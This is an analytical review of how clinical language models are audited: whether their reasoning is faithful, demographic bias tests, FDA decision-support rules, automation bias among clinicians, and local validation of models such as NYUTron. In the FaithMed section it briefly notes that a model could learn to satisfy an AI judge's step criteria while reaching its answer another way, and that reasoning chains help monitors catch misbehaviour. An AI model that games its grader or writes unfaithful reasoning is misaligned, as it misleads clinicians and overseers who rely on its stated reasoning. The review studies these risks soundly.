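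Chains may also be useful even if we don't call them explanations. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a chain can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even if it leaves things out, as it did for gpt-oss-120b. They also report the argument that a model needs the chain on hard problems because it has to write down intermediate results to continue. If that is right, a chain that calculates a drug dose from weight and kidney function deserves more trust than one attached to a fact the model can recall. Most of the medical tests above used exam questions, many of which need little more than recall, so they may underestimate how much chains matter in harder cases.

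### Training for faithful reasoning

Developers can also try to train models to reason better. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for each step of its reasoning as well as for its final answer. The model can search medical texts as it works. An AI judge scores each step against 15 criteria in five groups: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. Clinicians helped design the criteria, and a medical expert made the final edits.

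Training compares several attempts at the same question. Each step's learning signal is

A = A(outcome) + 0.05 × A(process)

A(outcome) is how many standard deviations the attempt's final answer scored above the average for all attempts. A(process) is how many standard deviations the step scored above similar steps on the criteria. If an attempt is 1 standard deviation above average on the outcome and one of its steps is 2 above average on the criteria, that step gets 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.1. The reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct, but a well-argued step gets slightly more than a careless one in the same attempt.

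FaithMed trained two very small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Its method raised average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks from 41.0% to 47.8% for the smaller model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for the larger, compared with rewarding the answer alone. The mean gain is 5.8 points, but the paper's introduction gives 10.8, which its results don't support. The larger model's accuracy fell on one benchmark, the health questions of MMLU-Pro, from 66.1% to 63.5%. Its score for acquiring evidence was 53.9, up from 30.2 for the untrained model, but its score for assessing the decision reached only 19.1 out of 100.

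Zhang and colleagues use "faithful" differently, to describe reasoning that sticks to the retrieved evidence, as rated by an AI judge. A model could learn to write steps the judge rates highly and still get its answer some other way. The researchers acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

One FaithMed example would make a good test of whether the answer depends on the chain. A 12-year-old with leprosy has four skin patches. The guidance the model retrieved recommends two drugs, and adds a third, clofazimine, for patients with six or more patches. FaithMed's chain cites the four patches and chooses two drugs. An auditor could change the question to eight patches, which changes the correct answer, and check that both the chain and the prescription change to match. The auditor could then restore the question and change "four" to "eight"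 only in the chain. If the model now adds clofazimine, it is using the chain. If it still prescribes two drugs, it has probably used the patch count in the question instead.

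## Testing for demographic bias in the model's predictions

One of three common tests for demographic bias is to edit the patient's race, sex or insurance and check whether two people with the same illness get different answers. An auditor can use the same kind of edit to test whether a model responds to the illness itself, for example by changing "four" patches to "eight".

The second test is the fill-in test, which is also used to probe for medical facts. The auditor compares the probability the model assigns to a word for different groups, such as "agitated" in a sentence about a Black man and in the same sentence about a White man. In the third test, the auditor runs the model on unedited records of real patients with known outcomes and compares its error rates between groups.

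| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in probabilities | The model associates a group with a word | Whether any prediction depends on that association |
| Swapped description | The description changed the answer, if the change exceeds the model's ordinary variation | Which of the two answers is right, or what happens with real notes |
| Error rates by group | How often the model misses or wrongly flags real patients in each group | The cause of a gap, which may be the model, the labels or the illness |

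In the last test, auditors usually compare three rates between two groups. The parity gap is the difference in the share of patients the model flags. The recall gap is the difference in the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and the specificity gap is the difference in the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. All three gaps are uncertain when a group is small. For example, if 20 patients in a group die and the model flags 15 of them, recall is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%.

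### When a different answer is justified

A changed answer is evidence of bias only if the edited detail should make no difference to care. Suppose a patient with a kidney stone is pacing in pain. If the model recommends a strong opioid when he is described as White but only paracetamol when he is described as Black, with the same findings, that is bias, because race is not a medical reason for weaker pain relief.

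Suppose a 28-year-old has sudden lower abdominal pain and feels faint. If the patient is a woman, the model should raise the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, and recommend a pregnancy test. Giving a man and a woman identical advice here would be a dangerous mistake.

Some details are harder to classify. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, point out that a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's advance call may be a sign of urgency. They call any changed answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and use "potential bias" only for changes without a clinical justification. Clinicians should decide which edits could justify a different answer before anyone sees the results, since it is easy to find a medical reason for a difference afterwards.

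### The first large audit of a clinical encoder

In *Hurtful Words*, Haoran Zhang, Amy Lu and colleagues continued pretraining SciBERT, an encoder for scientific papers, on MIMIC-III notes. They then looked for bias using both fill-in tests and error rates.

Their fill-in sentences followed the style of the notes, such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction". For each male or female word, they calculated

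score = ln [p(word in this sentence) / p(word beforehand)],

where the second probability adjusts for how readily the model predicts that word in general. For addiction, the average score was 0.02 for male words and −0.52 for female words. Since e^−0.52 is about 0.6, the female words were typically 40% less probable than their baseline.

SciBERT's scores differed significantly between the sexes for two of eight topics. After the model was trained on the notes, they differed significantly for seven, and it favoured male words in all of them. The researchers attribute this to the notes, in which most of the conditions appear more often among men. Mental illness doesn't fit that explanation, because 51.6% of the patients with it were women. Significance was also easy to reach, since the test for heart disease, for example, used 18,000 sentences, many of which seem to differ only in the patient's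 age or an abbreviation.

Hypertension shows why fill-in scores should be compared with actual disease rates. Men and women have it about equally often in the general population, but men make up 56% of the MIMIC patients with it, roughly their share of all patients in the study. The model had probably learned the sex ratio of intensive care patients in Boston. A later study, *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022), tested clinical BERT and an older word-vector model and also found gender associations that conflict with the medical literature.

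For the error-rate test, *Hurtful Words* kept the encoder fixed and trained classifiers on its output for 57 tasks. One task was predicting death in hospital. The other 56 came from 28 diagnosis tasks, each run once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note.

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Of these, higher recall for the group | Tasks with a significant specificity gap | Of these, higher specificity for the group |
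|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 | 48 | 3 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 | 30 | 25 |

About three of 57 tests would reach significance by chance, so the 33 recall gaps for Medicare (US public insurance mainly for people over 65) are much stronger evidence than the five for Black patients. The direction of the gender result is also uncertain, because if each task were equally likely to favour men or women, at least 8 of 13 would favour men 29% of the time.

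The researchers describe the recall gaps as mostly favouring the majority group, with language as the exception, but in the table higher recall often comes with lower specificity. The classifiers flag Medicare patients more often, which catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. This can happen when one cut-off is used for two groups with different rates of illness, even if the model ranks patients equally well in both. The results for Black patients are more worrying, because most of the significant gaps went against them on both measures.

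The labels were billing codes, which may contain errors or biases. If doctors underdiagnose heart disease in women, a model that misses the same cases will look accurate.

### An audit of where the bias comes from

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, asked whether Alsentzer and colleagues' Clinical BERT inherited its associations from the notes or created them. Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and inserted eight descriptions into each, combining four racial groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and White) with two sexes. The measure was the difference in log probability from a White man in the same sentence:

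difference = ln p(word | sentence, group) − ln p(word | sentence, White man)

If "agitated" has a probability of 0.020 for a White man and 0.015 for a Black man, the difference in log probability is ln 0.75, or −0.29. Soetan compared raw probabilities for words about the patient's part in decisions, such as "requested" and "agreed".

The model was less likely to predict "agitated" for Black men and women than for White men, and more likely to predict it for Hispanic and Asian men. The strongest results were lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and women.

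Soetan then counted how often each word occurs in the notes of patients in each racial group. "Refused" occurs about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' (15.4 against 7.8 per 10,000 tokens), yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan found contradictions like this in 21 of 32 significant results, and in 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of the bias itself, so rebalancing the training data probably wouldn't remove it.

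The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If the model's direction had nothing to do with the notes, we would expect 16 contradictions, and a fair coin would produce 21 or more about 5.5% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than that figure suggests, because the results aren't independent. Every comparison uses the same White male reference, and the results for men and women of one race share a single word count.

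The paper lists only 17 significant results. One concerns White women, for whom there is no separate word count. By the published counts, 13 of the other 16 listed results contradict the notes, so the 16 unlisted results must split evenly.

Nine of the 17 listed p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.05, and the test statistics imply that each test used only about 5 to 20 of the 98 sentences. Soetan reports that all 17 results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but a p-value of 0.050 could do so only if the correction left out the non-significant tests. With all the tests included, probably only three or four of the listed results would remain significant, all of them about "requested" and "agreed" for Black patients. Those results deserve a follow-up, though the paper doesn't give the size of the differences.

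The word counts may be the weakest part. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 and those for Hispanic patients are all multiples of 4.17, which suggests that these figures each represent a single occurrence. If so, the sample for Asian patients was only about 2,100 tokens, from a corpus of half a billion words. "Agitated" would have occurred six times for Black patients, and one fewer would have turned two contradictions into agreements. Seven of the 13 listed contradictions depend on a single occurrence in this way. The paper's appendix also gives different rates for "compliance", which reverse the order of Black and White patients.

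Even a reliable contradiction wouldn't prove that the model invented an association. Clinical BERT started from BioBERT and may have inherited the association from it. Soetan also grouped the notes by the race in the admission records, which the model was not given. The model could learn about race only from text that mentions or implies it, and such text may use these words differently.

A stronger design would fix the word list in advance, publish every comparison with its size, and use many more sentences per word. It would count words near explicit mentions of race across the whole corpus and give a confidence interval for each difference. It would also run the same test on BioBERT to show which associations existed before the clinical training. The most direct test would retrain the model on notes with the racial descriptions swapped or balanced. If the difference stayed the same, the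 original descriptions in the notes couldn't be its main cause.

### Swapping descriptions in generative models

The best-known study of generative models is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. The models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Recommending more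 care can harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure them.

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on triage in a children's emergency department, where each patient gets an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They added one phrase at a time to 352 real cases and told the models to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details. One MedGemma 27B model changed its answer after 41.2% of the additions, compared with 16.0% for the general Qwen2.5 7B, so medical training didn't guarantee consistent answers. A version of Qwen the team fine-tuned for triage changed only 5.3% of its answers.

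These totals exaggerate the bias because they compare notes with an added phrase to notes without one. The table gives the share of cases in which each phrase made the answer less or more urgent.

| Phrase added (% of cases) | Qwen, less urgent | Qwen, more urgent | Fine-tuned, less urgent | Fine-tuned, more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
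| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Adding "White" changed 16% of Qwen's answers and adding "Black" changed 19%, so most of the effect came from adding any phrase at all. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which some details shift the triage score whether their wording is positive or negative. Mentioning a stable home, however, mostly lowered the urgency, and mentioning homelessness mostly raised it, although the children's symptoms were the same.

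The same caution applies to *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), which added six descriptions of race and sex to the start of 150 exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from the answer given without a description. MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate (16.0%) and OpenBioLLM the highest. If a question gave no age, the program inserted "45-year-old", even before a case about a newborn. It also put "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before a question about a study's statistics that described no patient. Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a clean experiment. Xu and colleagues also edited age and sex, but to test whether the written reasoning mentions the change.

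### Separating bias from noise

Generative models can also change an answer when the prompt stays the same. The share of answers that differ on a repeat is called the noise floor, and the share that change in a swap test has to exceed it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite a result in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeats overall and in 17.9% of decisions about caution with controlled drugs. They had assumed 5% was enough to allow for random variation in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), their earlier audit of emergency triage. In that audit, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model, so the lowest of these rates may be mostly noise.

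In their pain study, which measured the noise directly, they gave 17 models, some with several settings, six pain cases they had written. They gave 14 of the models another 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, stated outright or implied by a name, and the models rated the pain and decided on an opioid. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, every difference in pain rating was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all of them higher ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

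The opioid results are less certain. Many models offered the drug to nearly every White man, which left little room for a difference. The panel also contained no specialised medical models, so the result isn't evidence that MedGemma or OpenBioLLM is free of this bias.

An auditor needs several names per group. Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but the gap was 0.13 points when the White man was called Greg Baker and 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported the effect of one name as a demographic pattern.

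The choice of model affected the opioid dose much more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patients got the higher dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's. Young and Matthews recommend treating the case, not the single response, as the unit of analysis. They also recommend auditing each configuration separately, because the higher dose appeared about 25 percentage points more often when the same Gemma weights ran on a different serving system.

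Their results don't refute those of Omar and colleagues, because the tasks, models and patient groups were different. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues (2026) that used patient outcomes to judge which changes in priority were harmful. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits and age led to harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed these problems.

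Short answers are also easier to compare than the text that many hospital tools produce. In *NEJM AI*, Chen and Alsentzer propose guidelines for categorising and detecting bias and apply them to two systems already in use, one for drafting replies to patients' messages and one for mental health chatbots. For drafted replies, an auditor could check whether two patients with the same complaint get the same advice, in equally clear language, and the same encouragement to come in.

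### Whether corrections work for real patients

None of these studies shows that a correction improved the outcomes of real patients. *Hurtful Words* came closest to a realistic test because it measured errors on hospital records. It penalised the encoder during pretraining for containing information about the patient's gender. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a parity gap stayed at 25 and the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A new classifier could still recover information about the protected groups from the "debiased" encoder.

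The method may also have the wrong goal. If the encoder contained no trace of gender, the model would flag men and women at the same rate even for a disease more common in one of them. Deleting race and sex from the note does not reliably hide the patient's group, because names, housing and other details can still indicate it. Suppressing template features, as Mu and Chen did, removes a different kind of shortcut, and an auditor would have to measure its effect on each group separately.

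Aljohani and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced the number of changed answers by two-thirds, but only on written cases. They confirmed the result on 245 handbook-style cases, but their fine-tuning data also included 245 such cases, so an auditor should check whether the two sets are the same. The other training labels came from nurses, whose decisions may also be biased. *EQUITRIAGE* cites an analysis of over 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which identical cases got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as female. A very stable model can still reproduce a bias like this.

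Outcomes alone wouldn't settle the matter either. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) notes that outcomes can't account for what the nurse could see at the time. A patient who recovers may have been a low priority, or may have recovered because the nurse acted quickly.

The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that better prompts and debiasing algorithms "showed promise", but called for validated methods before clinical use. When Omar and colleagues' study came out, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* listed pilots in hospitals, to measure real-world effects, among the next steps. A hospital that applies one of these corrections now should use its own patients' data to compare missed cases and false alarms in each demographic group before and after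 the change.

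## Deciding whether clinicians and regulators can rely on the model

A model can pass all the earlier checks and still harm patients if clinicians act on its mistakes. US law takes account of this risk by exempting software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device only if the clinicians can check the basis of the advice for themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

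### When advice software is a medical device

The FDA (2026) issued the current version of this guidance on 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January which, as National Law Review noticed, still treated urgency in one place as a reason to fail the third criterion below, although the FDA had moved most of that reasoning to the fourth. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria come from the law itself. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

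1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

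A model that reads only discharge notes should meet the first two criteria for the exemption, because the FDA counts discharge summaries and written scan reports as medical information. A single blood glucose result also counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern instead. Software that advises patients or caregivers can't use the exemption.

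The third criterion is harder to apply to a risk score. The FDA reads it as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive. The agency changed its position in January, and now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington, a law firm, notes that the FDA hasn't explained how a developer should judge what is clinically appropriate.

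The FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate include a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A tool that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, still counts as a device. A score for death within 30 days of discharge falls between the two, and its status probably depends on whether staff use it to plan care or to act immediately.

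### What independent review requires

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give users the following information in plain language:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs and why they are relevant
- how the developers built and validated it, on what data and with what results, including any groups of patients in whom it is untested or unreliable
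- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, and any expected inputs that are missing or corrupted

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must act. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA expects this bias to increase under time pressure, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it analyses only the patient's record.

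In one FDA example that resembles the use of a language model, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly described its purpose and users. The FDA still classifies it as a device, because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the validation data was independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

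A language model that reads a whole note has the same problem. The developer could add highlighted words or a written rationale, but both can be convincing without being faithful to how the model reached its output. The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applies to the patient, and it mentions usability testing, but it doesn't set a test for whether the explanation shown is faithful. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

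Clinicians can review some recommendations without knowing how the model works. If a model suggests a drug and cites a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and check that the patient fits it. But a doctor cannot confirm from a patient's note that the risk of death is 12% and not 6%. To trust a risk estimate, the doctor needs evidence about how often such predictions were right for similar patients.

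### Experiments on explanations and automation bias

The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA cites only one aeronautics paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. More recent medical experiments provide better evidence, and most support the concern.

The best-known test of explanations is Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Everyone saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with a deliberately biased model's. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

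| Predictions shown | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but this didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy they had lost, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The study tested heat maps on images, and doctors may find a highlighted sentence easier to judge.

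Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

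Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors did significantly worse than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

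A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning system with 72 physicians. They evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, together with a rating and a traffic light for each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other physicians' (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so the light could be green when all of them share ChatGPT's mistake. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

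*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence for explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone.

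Part of this gain may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The gain remained after adjusting for whether the advice was right. But in cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures barely support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a diagnosis with only a few words attached adopted between 25.0% and 30.6%, depending on whether those words were accurate. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did worst, adopting a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

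Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without access.

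Nearly all of these studies used written cases, in which a doctor has no patient to examine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real clinics and looked for signs that doctors copied its assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't copying wholesale, but because the comparison pooled all the notes, it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

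### Whether validation matters more than explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain a model's decision about one patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature there affected the decision, and the doctor then assumes a plausible medical reason that the model may not have used. They recommended thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed, and warned against requiring explanations before a model can be used clinically.

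A comparison with drugs supports the argument of Ghassemi and colleagues. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is only partly understood, because trials have shown that they work. But unlike a drug's chemistry, a language model's accuracy might change when a hospital redesigns its discharge form. If an explanation showed that the model depended on the form, the hospital would know about the risk before the redesign. Using explanations this way is compatible with their argument, which was mainly about explanations for individual patients.

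Explanations sometimes help clinicians. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

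Clinicians want explanations for some decisions more than others. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse said there may be less need for a complex explanation when a tool assigns a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from chronic lung disease.

A hospital should validate the model before turning to explanations of its output, because explaining a single alarm does not show a doctor how often such alarms are right. If the hospital also wants explanations, it should test them on its own staff and include cases where the model is wrong. If explanations only make staff agree with the model more often, they will make its errors more harmful.

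### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a model warns staff about patients likely to die within 30 days of discharge. It has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 80% and a specificity of 80%, and 3.7% of patients die, as in Mu and Chen's data. Of 10,000 patients:

- 370 die, and the model flags 296 of them.
- 9,630 survive, and the model wrongly flags 1,926 of them.
- The model raises 2,222 alarms in total, of which 296, or 13%, are correct.

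About seven in eight of the model's alarms are wrong, but a doctor who hears that it is "80% accurate" may assume that four in five are right. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, staff will spend 370 hours on them, or 75 minutes for each death correctly predicted. This review time may be worthwhile if it leads to a useful conversation about care, but not if it only confirms what the team already knew.

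Precision depends on how common the outcome is, as it does for rare relations in text mining. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 4% of alarms would be correct if 1% of patients died, and 31% if 10% died. At 3.7% mortality, specificity would have to rise to about 97%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the alarms to be correct. The developer's published precision is therefore of little use to a hospital unless its patients die at a similar rate.

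### Testing the model at a new hospital

The safest way to start is silent running, in which the hospital connects the model to its live records, hides the output from staff, and compares the predictions with what happens to the patients. This can reveal problems that a test on archived notes would miss, such as a doctor finishing a note after the model has read it or a data feed cutting off the medication list.

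The length of the silent run should depend on the number of deaths, not the number of notes. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 8 points either way, the auditor needs about 100 deaths, which means 2,700 discharges at 3.7% mortality. Equal precision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take 27,000 discharges. Few hospitals can wait that long, so the auditor should choose the most important groups in advance and publish the wide confidence intervals for smaller ones, so that readers don't take a lack of data as evidence that the model is unbiased.

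If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

Suppose the predicted odds of death are twice the true odds at every level of risk. Setting a = −0.69 and b = 1 halves the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%. A value of b between 0 and 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Recalibration with a positive b keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. If the ranking itself is poor, the hospital needs to fine-tune the model on local notes or choose another.

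The auditor should fit a and b on data from one period and check them on data from a later one. The auditor should also check calibration separately for each important group, because a model can be well calibrated overall while it overestimates risk for one group and underestimates it for another.

Monitoring has to continue after staff start to see the output. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), which tested a readmission model on 16 groups of patients, notes that academic systems rarely include the monitoring and alerts that safe use requires. Some warning signs appear within a day, such as a jump in the share of patients flagged or a fall in the average length of notes. Changes in recall and calibration take longer to detect because the hospital has to wait 30 days for each outcome.

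If an alarm leads to care that prevents a death, the hospital's records will count it as a false alarm, and the model's precision will seem to fall. Monitoring staff should therefore record what clinicians did after each alarm. To measure the benefit itself, the hospital would have to give the extra care, or the alarm, to a random half of suitable patients.

### NYUTron in use

In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained NYUTron, an encoder with 109 million weights, on 4.1 billion words of clinical notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then fine-tuned it to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Its AUROC was 0.841 on notes from the same years as the training data, 0.802 on later notes, and 0.787 in a live run from January to April 2022, when its predictions didn't affect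 care. A hospital that relied on the first figure would have overestimated how well the model performed in the live run.

In the live run, 3,271 of 29,286 discharges led to a readmission. NYUTron predicted 82.3% of these readmissions, with a precision of 20.6%. These figures imply that it flagged about 13,100 discharges, or 45% of the total, and that its specificity was only about 60%. A hospital can't give special attention to nearly half of its patients, so it would need a higher threshold, which would cause it to miss more readmissions.

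Six physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted and judged 27 of them preventable. If that sample is typical, about one flag in 18 identified a preventable readmission. NYUTron also gave planned readmissions an average predicted probability of 82%, compared with 32% for unplanned ones. Raising the threshold would therefore shift the flags towards patients who already had a return visit planned. An auditor could catch this problem by checking whether the label includes planned readmissions before looking at the scores.

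Performance also varied from month to month and between departments and demographic groups. When Jiang and colleagues compared hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn, the model always performed better at a hospital if they had fine-tuned it on that hospital's notes rather than the other's.

Jiang and colleagues wrote that the ultimate validation must come from randomised trials of care based on the predictions. NVIDIA, which collaborated on the model, reported in 2023 that NYUTron had processed more than 50,000 discharges, that physicians were receiving its predictions by email, and that a trial was planned. No results of that trial seem to have been published.

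Washington Square News (2026) reports that NYU researchers now also use NYUTron to predict which patients will need a nursing facility, with 88% accuracy, and plan to test this in a clinical setting. As with deaths after discharge, the accuracy figure means little without knowing how common the outcome is.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes a successor called Lang1, a family of generative models trained on NYU notes and web text and tested on five hospital tasks, including predicting readmission, length of stay and insurance denials. Without fine-tuning, no model had an AUROC above 0.72 on any task except mortality, and several models with high scores on medical exam questions did poorly. The fine-tuned one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 outperformed much larger general models.

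Lang1 also transferred well to another hospital. When predicting readmission in MIMIC-III, a version fine-tuned on NYU notes scored only 1.2 AUROC points below one fine-tuned on MIMIC. This is encouraging for hospitals with few labelled notes, though AUROC measures prediction, not benefit to patients.

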